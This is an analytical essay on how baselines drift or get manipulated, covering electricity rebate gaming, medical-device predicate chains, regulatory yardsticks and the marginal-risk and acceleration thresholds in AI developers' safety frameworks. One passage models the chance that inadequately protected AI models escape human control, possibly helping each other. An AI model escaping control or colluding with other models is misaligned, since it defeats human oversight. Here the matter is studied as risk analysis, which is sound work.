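In a long season where every day has the same probability p of being an event day, a longer averaging period does not weaken the incentive, because each day counts for less but stays in the average for longer. M equals N × p/(1 − p), so the extra unit is worth r × p/(1 − p) whatever N is. When one day in ten is an event day, wasting a unit earns back about 11 percent of the rebate. When nine days in ten are, it earns nine times the rebate, because event days do not enter the average and the same few ordinary days serve as the baseline repeatedly. In some markets, customers can largely choose how often they have an event day by offering to sell reductions.

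### A paper mill that froze its baseline

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) describes how Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, used this feature of a New England programme. The mill needed about 20 megawatts (MW) and generated part of this itself. The grid operator set the mill's first baseline from the power it drew from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on five working days in July 2007. On each of those days, the mill cut its generator's output by 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m. and restored it just after 6 p.m. Replacement power from the grid cost about $10,000 over the five days.

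The mill then offered to reduce its electricity use on almost every working day, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The grid operator accepted almost all these offers, and days with an accepted offer did not enter the baseline. The mill had confirmed with Constellation, the company that handled its enrolment, that accepted offers would freeze the baseline. Over about six months the grid operator paid out $445,901, of which the mill received $379,016. The payments ended in February 2008, when the operator raised the minimum price to $121 and the mill's offers no longer succeeded.

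FERC assumed that the mill would otherwise have run its generator as fully as possible, as it usually did. On that assumption, the baseline was about 3 MW too high, and the generator's schedule shows how the mill raised it. FERC also found that the mill did this knowingly, because the cuts in the generator's output matched the measuring hours, the mill asked how to keep the baseline from changing, and it did not reduce its use afterwards.

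The mill denied creating a misleading baseline on purpose. In 2013, FERC ordered it to repay the $379,016 and pay a $5 million penalty, then went to court to enforce the order. The mill went bankrupt before any court ruled on whether it committed fraud. In the 2016 settlement, it accepted the facts and the sums but neither admitted nor denied fraud. FERC expected to recover only part of the money.

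### Stadium lights in Baltimore

The stadium that Wang and Tang mention is Camden Yards, a baseball park in Baltimore. It was part of a case against Enerwise, a company that enrolled customers in PJM's emergency programme and shared the payments with them. The park's owner, the Maryland Stadium Authority, was one of those customers. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), PJM announced one day in September 2010 that an emergency would start in two hours. Witnesses saw the stadium lights come on just after the announcement, although the home team had no game there that day.

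Under the method Enerwise used, the baseline was the stadium's consumption in the hours around the emergency. Switching on the lights beforehand made the later drop look larger and added load to a grid that was about to run short of power. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them in May 2009 to turn on everything they could before such events. PJM had recently introduced compulsory tests with a penalty for companies that fell short, so Enerwise had a reason to want a large drop even without extra payments.

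FERC's investigators compared the reported reductions with those the stadium would have shown without the extra load. They concluded that the reductions were overstated in an August 2009 test and three emergencies in 2010. The testimony about Enerwise's instruction is more direct evidence of intent than anything in the carbon-credit records. Enerwise accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

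Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty, spend $500,000 on better metering and controls, and return $20,726 in profits. Those profits came not from the lights but from a promise to supply 1.8 MW of reductions with a second backup generator, which Enerwise knew or should have known could not run reliably alongside the first. Somebody had moved the baseline, and it was wrong, but nobody profited from that because PJM noticed the stadium's odd consumption in 2010 and paid nothing for the inflated part. The stadium had in any case met its commitments in all three emergencies.

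Enforcement cases over these payments do not always involve a baseline. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) settled an investigation into whether Voltus, another company that enrols customers, and its former chief executive had registered customers in a Midwestern programme without the customers' knowledge or consent. Customers who did not know they were enrolled had no reason to inflate their consumption.

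### Participants with more experience

Enforcement cases do not show how common manipulation is, because they come to light when somebody notices something odd. Chen and Kleit looked for manipulation among all 71 businesses, colleges, hospitals and other customers in the Philadelphia area that sold reductions in electricity use to PJM between January 2010 and August 2011.

One tactic requires no wasted electricity. In one example, a shipyard uses 100 megawatt-hours in each hour of Monday and Tuesday, when it makes steel, and 60 from Wednesday to Friday, when it assembles ships. It offers to sell a reduction of 40 on the last three days of every week. Its offers remove those days from its baseline, which stays at 100, so PJM pays for a reduction that is only the shipyard's normal routine.

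On average, participants' baselines rose by 15 percent over the period, while peak demand in the area rose by 1 to 2 percent. Area-wide demand is a weak counterfactual for 71 customers, particularly as many of the smaller ones left during the first winter. When small customers leave, the average baseline rises even if none of the remaining customers has changed anything.

Comparing each participant with itself avoids this problem. In that comparison, each additional hour of selling reductions was associated with a baseline 0.9 kilowatt-hours higher, so 1,000 hours were associated with a rise of about 8 percent of the average baseline. An estimate that also used differences between participants was ten times as large, which suggests that most of the larger estimate reflects which customers sold reductions most often.

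Chen and Kleit's more specific test concerns mild days that follow hot ones. Air conditioning on the hot days has raised the baseline, the customer now needs less power, and the market price is usually low. An honest seller has little reason to offer a reduction at a low price, but a seller who understands the formula knows that the baseline is too high. Inexperienced participants were less likely to sell on such days, and experienced ones were more likely to. In one of Chen and Kleit's statistical models, the turning point comes at around 500 hours of experience, or about 40 event days, but the coefficients in the others imply only 12 to 15 hours.

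The results are good evidence that baselines were too high on these days, but weaker evidence that participants had learned to exploit them. The models of when participants sell do not compare each participant with its own earlier behavior. A business that offers reductions every day, whatever the weather, will gain experience quickly and sell on many mild days even if it has not learned to exploit the baseline. Chen and Kleit also had no data on consumption on the ordinary days that set the baseline, so they infer intent from participants' choice of days and cannot show whether anyone used extra power to raise a baseline. Wolak's Anaheim trial, by contrast, had a control group that showed what similar households used.

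## Medical devices and AI models judged against what is already on the market

The carbon and electricity schemes mostly compared participants with their own past. Other rules compare a new product with products already on sale, so each approval changes the comparison for the next one. A company can shift this baseline without meaning to, by selling what the rule allows.

### Medical devices and their predecessors

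In the United States, most new moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, an earlier device that is legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The highest-risk devices normally take another route, which requires evidence about the device itself, usually from clinical trials.

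The manufacturer chooses the predicate, which may be a competitor's product. The law took effect in 1976 and accepted devices already on sale as the first predicates, although no regulator had reviewed most of them. A device cleared by comparison with one of these can then serve as a predicate itself. Small differences can add up along the chain, so a device may closely resemble its predicate but not the first device in the chain.

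*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain for the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. The chain contained 95 devices and went back more than five decades. It included older metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. The manufacturer did not have to test the ASR XL in patients before selling it, and recalled it in 2010 after joint registry records showed that unusually many patients needed a second operation.

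In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) Pathway and Risk of Subsequent Recalls*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) studied 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA uses this category for defects that could cause serious injury or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56, or 44 percent, had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Among the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

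Devices with a recalled predicate were about 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to face a Class I recall. Part of this difference may reflect the type of device, since an infusion pump can fail in more dangerous ways than a bandage and its predicate is usually another infusion pump. A recall may also concern a manufacturing fault that a successor does not share. But a product's failure does not by itself remove it from the baseline, because a recall leaves the original clearance in place unless the FDA or a court takes further action.

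What a device does can also change along a chain of predicates. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, traced AI-based devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that contained no AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed from one link to the next. Few recalls so far appeared to involve the AI component, so the concern is what the comparison can establish, not a record of injuries.

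The case for the route is that most new devices differ little from old ones. If a manufacturer changes the coating on a catheter, years of patients using the old version are better evidence about the new one than a small trial would be, and requiring a trial for every such change would delay improvements. The FDA can also ask for clinical data when a comparison on paper is not enough. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, recommended that the United States replace the route because it was never designed to establish safety and effectiveness. The Institute stressed that it was not calling the devices already cleared unsafe.

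The argument from experience is strong when the predicate has a long, good record, but much weaker when the predicate is new or surgeons abandoned it years ago. Neither the hip's chain of predicates nor the recall figures show that a manufacturer split a large change into small steps to get it through review. The chain would look the same if every company had only copied and adjusted what was already on sale.

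### Marginal risk and its baselines

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish *safety frameworks*, documents that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Many of these frameworks rely on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, rather than total, or absolute, risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) considers this sensible in general, because catastrophes are rare and depend so heavily on circumstances that nobody can reliably estimate their absolute probability, while a comparison can still be informative.

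The choice of baseline then determines the answer. Williams and colleagues list four possibilities: what people can do on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available.

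Suppose an untrained group using 2023 technology has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous project. Each new model raises the chance by 1 percentage point, and developers refuse to release any model that adds more than 2 points. If they compare each model with the best one already available (the post-AI baseline), every release adds 1 point and passes, and after ten releases the chance is 11 percent. If they compare it with 2023 technology, the third release adds 3 points and fails. The post-AI baseline drifts for the same reason as in the example of the reservoir whose level may rise by 1 percent per action: each permitted increase raises the baseline for the next.

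A pre-AI baseline also has drawbacks. A model no more capable than one anybody can download would fail the test, although withholding it would protect nobody. The comparison also gets harder each year, as fewer experts work as they did in 2023. Alaga and Chen found that developers' frameworks were inconsistent about which of the two baselines they used, so a reader cannot tell whether "little added risk" means that a model is fairly harmless or that it is dangerous but similar to models already available.

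### Frameworks that refer to competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Framework | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
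| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security levels if publicly available models are about as capable and less secure |
| Meta | February 2025 | Counts a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what the model adds to available tools, including downloadable models |
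| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what the model adds to public research and existing tools |

The last two do not mention competitors, but a rival's model could count as an available tool. Read literally, the Meta test has the odd consequence that if two equally capable models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical, because the attack would not depend on either one in particular.

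Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in tort law. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

Other industries commonly compare new products with existing ones, but the comparison often works in the opposite direction. European transport regulation uses a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline becomes stricter as the best systems improve, whereas a baseline set by the least careful competitor becomes looser as that competitor gets worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because another airline has killed more passengers.

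### When weaker safeguards would leave total risk unchanged

The argument for matching a competitor is that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model without them is available. To act on this, a developer has to establish that the other model has the dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk.

Even a model's capability is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It would have had less information about a rival's model. Published test results may be exaggerated or based on different methods, and companies keep some safeguards secret. A developer that overestimates a rival's capability, or overlooks one of its safeguards, will conclude that it may relax its own safeguards,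 while the opposite mistakes lead it to keep them. Williams and colleagues expect competitive pressure to favour mistakes that justify relaxing safeguards.

For deliberate misuse, they set out three conditions under which total risk would stay the same, given two equally capable models:

- People who want to cause harm know about the less protected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- Using both models together gives them no extra advantage.

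The first two conditions may fail because attackers, like other customers, tend to use familiar models. Suppose that thirty of a hundred would-be attackers know of the less protected model and have the skill to run it. If the better-known model drops its safeguards, the number who can get help rises from thirty to a hundred. Williams and colleagues consider the third condition unlikely to hold because models have different strengths, and an attacker can use each for the part of the job it does best.

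Accidents are a clearer case, since harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards has 10 million users and gives dangerous medical advice to one in a million of them each month, or 10 people. A better protected chatbot has 100 million users and one-tenth the rate, so it also has 10 cases a month. If the second company adopts the first company's standard, its cases rise to 100 and the total rises from 20 to 110.

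The same is true of models that might escape human control. If one inadequately protected model has a 1 percent chance of escaping, two have an almost 2 percent chance that at least one escapes if the escapes are independent, and a higher chance if the models can help each other. Total risk in these cases is closer to the sum of all the models' risks, but the argument for matching a competitor in effect depends on it being only the risk of the worst model.

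Accurate assessments would not entirely remove the problem. Williams and colleagues warn that a single developer that abandons its safeguards could set the standard for everyone else at once. Or many developers could each accept an increase in risk that is small on its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this gradual increase "risk creep".

### The reasons and conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic give

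Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a system with a dangerous capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

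The condition that OpenAI stay ahead of the other developer limits drift. If every other company followed the same rule, standards could fall towards the weakest developer's level but no lower, unless that developer relaxed its safeguards again. However, the framework sets no limit on the total of several increases in risk that are each too small to count as raising it "meaningfully".

Anthropic began with a narrower exception. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By May 2025, the policy allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be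 small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The earlier policy promised strict safeguards with an exception for competitors. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure and is the latest version listed on the company's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026.

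The stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses to add protections while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. This is a real drawback of pausing, and a rule based only on absolute risk would not account for it. But the argument also depends on a prediction about competitors that the developer making the argument has an interest in believing.

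Version 3.4 puts procedural checks on such arguments. Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, which must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain how that comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve it.

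These checks make a comparison with competitors visible and harder to approve, but they do not set a level of total risk at which the comparison no longer counts.

An appendix uses competitors as a baseline in the other direction. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it has a significant lead |
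| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The first commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second requires strong evidence about *all* such competitors, so a single careless competitor is enough to suspend it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

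The same policy also contains a fixed baseline, which later releases by Anthropic or anyone else cannot move. One of its thresholds concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

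### Comparison in the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also allows some comparisons with models already available. Its sixth commitment, on security, exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anybody can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption covers more models each time somebody, possibly the company seeking the exemption, openly releases a stronger one.

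Williams and colleagues read this as permission to compare a model's security risks with those of open models, but find it less clear whether companies may compare safety risks with those of a competitor's model. The Code lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. This resembles the 510(k) route, which also accepts products that predate the rule. Because of the knowledge requirement, a developer is more likely to use its own earlier model as the reference than a rival's.

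### A threshold tied to past speed

Some thresholds compare the current speed of progress with its past speed. If AI begins to do much of AI research, each generation of models could help build the next one faster, and dangerous capabilities could arrive before anybody has prepared for them. Anthropic therefore set a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently software uses it. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold was two years of that growth in one year, or 35 × 35, which the company rounded to about 1,000-fold.

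Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the dates in its threshold, which was now AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The two differ because research also needs computing power for experiments, so doubling researchers' output does not double progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April 2026, according to its policy page. The page presents the new wording as a clarification, while the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes".

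By version 3.4, the dates had gone. Apart from a separate test for models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, the threshold now requires

current rate of progress ≥ 2 × the higher of two rates

The two baseline rates are the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

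Anthropic explained the July revision with a case in which AI makes research much faster while other sources of progress run out. Progress could then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because nothing suggests that progress is about to accelerate out of control. That is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose, but the revision also replaces a historical period that anybody can look up with two quantities that Anthropic has to judge. One is a counterfactual, and the other depends on when AI's help became "significant".

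In the policy's own example, which uses an illustrative figure and not Anthropic's estimate, baseline growth is 9-fold a year, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. Measured against the older estimate of 35-fold a year, 81-fold growth is only about 1.2 years' progress in one year. The same year could therefore reach the threshold of a doubled rate under the first baseline and fall far short of it under the second.

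### Fixed and rolling periods

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though with considerable uncertainty.

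AI progressed quickly during the comparison period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A period that starts in March 2024 therefore sets a higher baseline than one that ends that month.

The table shows the effect with invented figures. An index rises by 10 points a year until early 2024, by 15 a year until October 2025 and by 28.5 in the following year. Each entry is the pace as a multiple of the baseline.

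| Baseline | Year to October 2026 | Next year, if the pace stays the same | Next year, if the pace rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to early 2024 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| The previous twelve months | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 2, the first year is well past the threshold when measured against the oldest baseline, but just short of it when measured against the more recent ones. A year later, the rolling baseline already includes the acceleration. If the pace rose by half every year, the rolling comparison would stay at 1.5 and never reach the threshold, even though progress would be more than seven times as fast after five years.

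Researchers have avoided this problem by using a fixed period as the baseline. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, asked forecasters whether some two-year period before 2029 would see as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Later events cannot change that baseline, though the study still found signs that participants had understood the question differently.

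Accounts of METR's result show how easily a baseline can change when a result is retold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described progress as about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gave the comparison period as the previous twelve months. METR used a nineteen-month period, so anyone who repeated the comparison a year later from either description would be using a different baseline.

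Version 3.4 of the policy follows neither pattern exactly. Its baseline excludes progress that Anthropic attributes largely to AI, so it does not roll forward automatically. But a burst of progress from other causes raises the baseline permanently if it lasts three generations of models. If Anthropic classifies the speedup of 2025 as progress without significant AI help, it raises the bar for all later progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the speedup came from factors other than AI, but it also called its models a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

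### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the private version and calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A baseline 1.5 percent lower would have brought the factor to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

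The uncertainty in these estimates is far larger than their distance from the threshold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's later estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR considered that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, which would be an error in the baseline, not in the current rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concluded that progress had already crossed the threshold.

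On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met the policy's threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing its determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. On 9 November, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

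Relying on expectations avoids the delay inherent in any comparison with the past. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. But a forecast is harder to check than a record, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

If a model crosses the threshold for being highly capable and a Risk Report covering it leaves out important information, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine the unredacted version. The commitments about competitors also begin to apply once Anthropic has such a model or is about to develop one. A developer under such a rule would benefit from a higher baseline. Under version 3.4, Anthropic estimates the baseline itself and can reword the threshold with its board's approval.

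That leaves room for drift, though the policy texts do not show that Anthropic or any other developer has exploited it. In this case, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when METR's central estimate of the observed acceleration was still slightly below 2, a figure Anthropic could have used as a reason to wait.

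## Baselines designed to resist manipulation

Anthropic's earlier threshold measured progress against the years 2018 to 2024, which nothing done later can change. Using a fixed past period is the simplest way to limit an optimizer's influence over its baseline. Other designs base the baseline on someone else's behaviour, make it harder to move, or stop rewarding the optimizer for moving it.

### Records that close before the rule begins

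If a utility calculates a household's normal use from last year's meter readings and never updates the figure, running a heater in the empty garage costs the household 0.20 per kWh and earns it nothing.

This protection fails if the household knows in advance which readings will count. Suppose the utility announces in spring that average use on 20 afternoons in June will be the baseline for five years, with ten event days a year and a rebate of 1.00 per kWh. One kWh wasted on one of those afternoons raises the baseline by 0.05 kWh for each of the 50 event days. That kWh costs the household 0.20 and earns it 2.50 in rebates. Under a rolling average, the same kWh would drop out within weeks, so fixing the baseline increases the reward for inflating it while it is being set. The Lincoln mill froze its baseline after five days of extra grid power, and the carbon-credit plants had more than a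 year to raise their caps.

The safest record is one from before anybody expected the rule. Todd, Cappers and colleagues (2019), in *Spillover as a cause of bias in baseline evaluation methods*, point out that customers may hear of a scheme and change their behaviour before it starts. They also note that an old record becomes less relevant the longer a customer stays in the scheme. For example, a household whose children have moved out would collect rebates for the drop in use that followed.

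Regulators of electricity networks typically fix a network company's revenue formula for three to five years and let the company keep what it saves in that time, according to Pollitt (2026) in *The role of benchmarking in incentive regulation*. The length is a compromise, because a longer period makes the formula more outdated and a shorter one brings back the ratchet effect.

California used profit sharing to limit the damage from an outdated formula. For five years from 1996, Southern California Edison kept all gains and bore all losses while its rate of return stayed within half a percentage point of a target. Over a wider range, it shared gains and losses with customers. If its return had moved more than six points from the target, the regulator would have reopened the prices. Pollitt warns that resetting prices to restore a company's profits can keep an inefficient company going indefinitely.

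### Control groups

A utility can also measure normal use on the event day itself, using a control group of customers randomly kept out of the scheme, as in the Anaheim trial. Participants cannot raise this baseline by wasting electricity, because their use is not included in the control group's average.

Todd and colleagues used such a trial in Sacramento to check baselines that need no control group. Over two summers, some households paid 75 cents per kWh between 4 and 7 p.m. on about a dozen event days a year, and slightly less than the normal rate at other times. Some had volunteered, and the utility had enrolled others by default. The researchers measured the true savings against a control group, then estimated them again with a common formula, which averages electricity use on the four highest-use days of the last five ordinary weekdays and adjusts for the event day's conditions. The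 formula's estimate was only 46 percent of the true savings for volunteers and 39 percent for those enrolled by default.

These households faced a higher price, not a rebate, so none gained by moving a baseline. Much of the error came from *spillover*, meaning that households also used less on ordinary days, perhaps because they had reprogrammed the thermostat for every weekday. This lowered the average that served as the baseline.

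| Average underestimate, kWh per hour | Volunteers | Enrolled by default |
|---|---|---|
| Recent-days formula | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Part of this due to spillover | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Baseline from before the trial, adjusted for temperature | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In a rebate scheme, spillover would lower the baseline and deliberate inflation would raise it, so the baseline could look accurate on average even if both were distorting it.

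The pre-trial baseline had a smaller average error than the recent-days formula, but their estimates did not differ significantly. The pre-trial baseline also seemed to do worse in the last few events. Its ageing data could explain this, but there were too few events to establish the cause.

Another kind of spillover would affect the control group. If participants persuade neighbours in that group to save electricity, the measured savings will be too small.

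The larger limitation is that a lottery measures a group's average saving, not each household's. If the utility paid each household for using less than the control average, a person living alone would be paid for doing nothing. Matching each participant with similar control customers would be fairer, but if the matches depend on past consumption, a participant can use more beforehand to be matched with a heavier user. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* argues that control-group baselines still give participants an incentive to inflate their baselines, and it counts the extra customers and meters as a cost.

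### Comparison with other firms

A local monopoly has no rival to undercut it, and if the regulator simply reimburses its costs, it has little reason to reduce them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that the price a firm receives should depend on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. In a simple version with n firms,

price cap for firm i = sum of the other firms' unit costs / (n − 1)

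A firm that cuts its unit cost by 1 keeps the whole saving, because its own cost is not in the formula. If the regulator averages over all n firms instead, the firm's cap falls by 1/n, so with two firms each keeps half of what it saves.

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under yardstick competition*, work through an example with two firms. Managers dislike the effort of keeping costs down, so a unit cost of c gives them a benefit of 40c − c². At a price of p, customers buy 34 − p/2 units. When the cap depends only on the other firm, raising c slightly costs a firm its sales volume in lost profit and gains its managers 40 − 2c. The firms stop where the two are equal. In equilibrium price equals cost, so

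40 − 2c = 34 − c/2, which gives c = 4

This cost is also the best for society, because a small price cut saves customers the size of the cut times the number of units sold. If the cap is the average of both firms' costs, a firm loses only half as much by raising its cost, so the right-hand side is halved and c comes to about 13.1.

Shleifer warned that firms could defeat the scheme by colluding. If both firms in the example let their costs rise to 20, both caps rise to 20 and each firm's payoff is 400. If they compete, each earns 144 when its cap excludes its own cost and 353 when its own cost is included. Excluding a firm's own cost therefore strengthens its incentive to cut costs but also gives it far more to gain from collusion.

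Potters and colleagues had students play this game in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. When the cap excluded a firm's own cost, 56 percent of pairs colluded perfectly in more than half the rounds, compared with fewer than 20 percent when the cap included that cost. Total welfare reached 76 percent of its maximum when the cap excluded the firm's own cost, although the predicted level was 100 percent. When the cap included it, welfare reached 88 percent, close to the predicted 91 percent.

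*Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) tested four formulas on pairs of firms in which one was twice the size of the other. Subjects could chat before each round. A price of 12 was the most profitable for colluding firms.

| What sets the price cap | Predicted price if firms compete | Actual average price | Share of rounds with every cost at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
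| The other firm's cost | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56% |
| Average cost, weighted by size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43% |
| Average cost, unweighted | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71% |
| The lowest cost of any firm | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92% |

Comparing every firm with the most efficient one gave the highest prices, even though the rule sounds strict. When all firms have equally high costs, a firm that cuts its costs becomes the most efficient, so its cap falls by the full amount of the cut and its profit does not improve. No firm therefore has a reason to cut costs first, even without collusion.

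In further tests with two or three firms of various sizes, the average price was 9.71 when the formula excluded a firm's own cost and 10.32 when it used the weighted average. The difference was only marginally significant, and for two equal firms, the case that Potters and colleagues had studied, excluding a firm's own cost led to the higher price. Under every formula, prices stayed much closer to 12 than to 1. Real firms would risk prosecution for such conversations, but they also deal with one another for decades.

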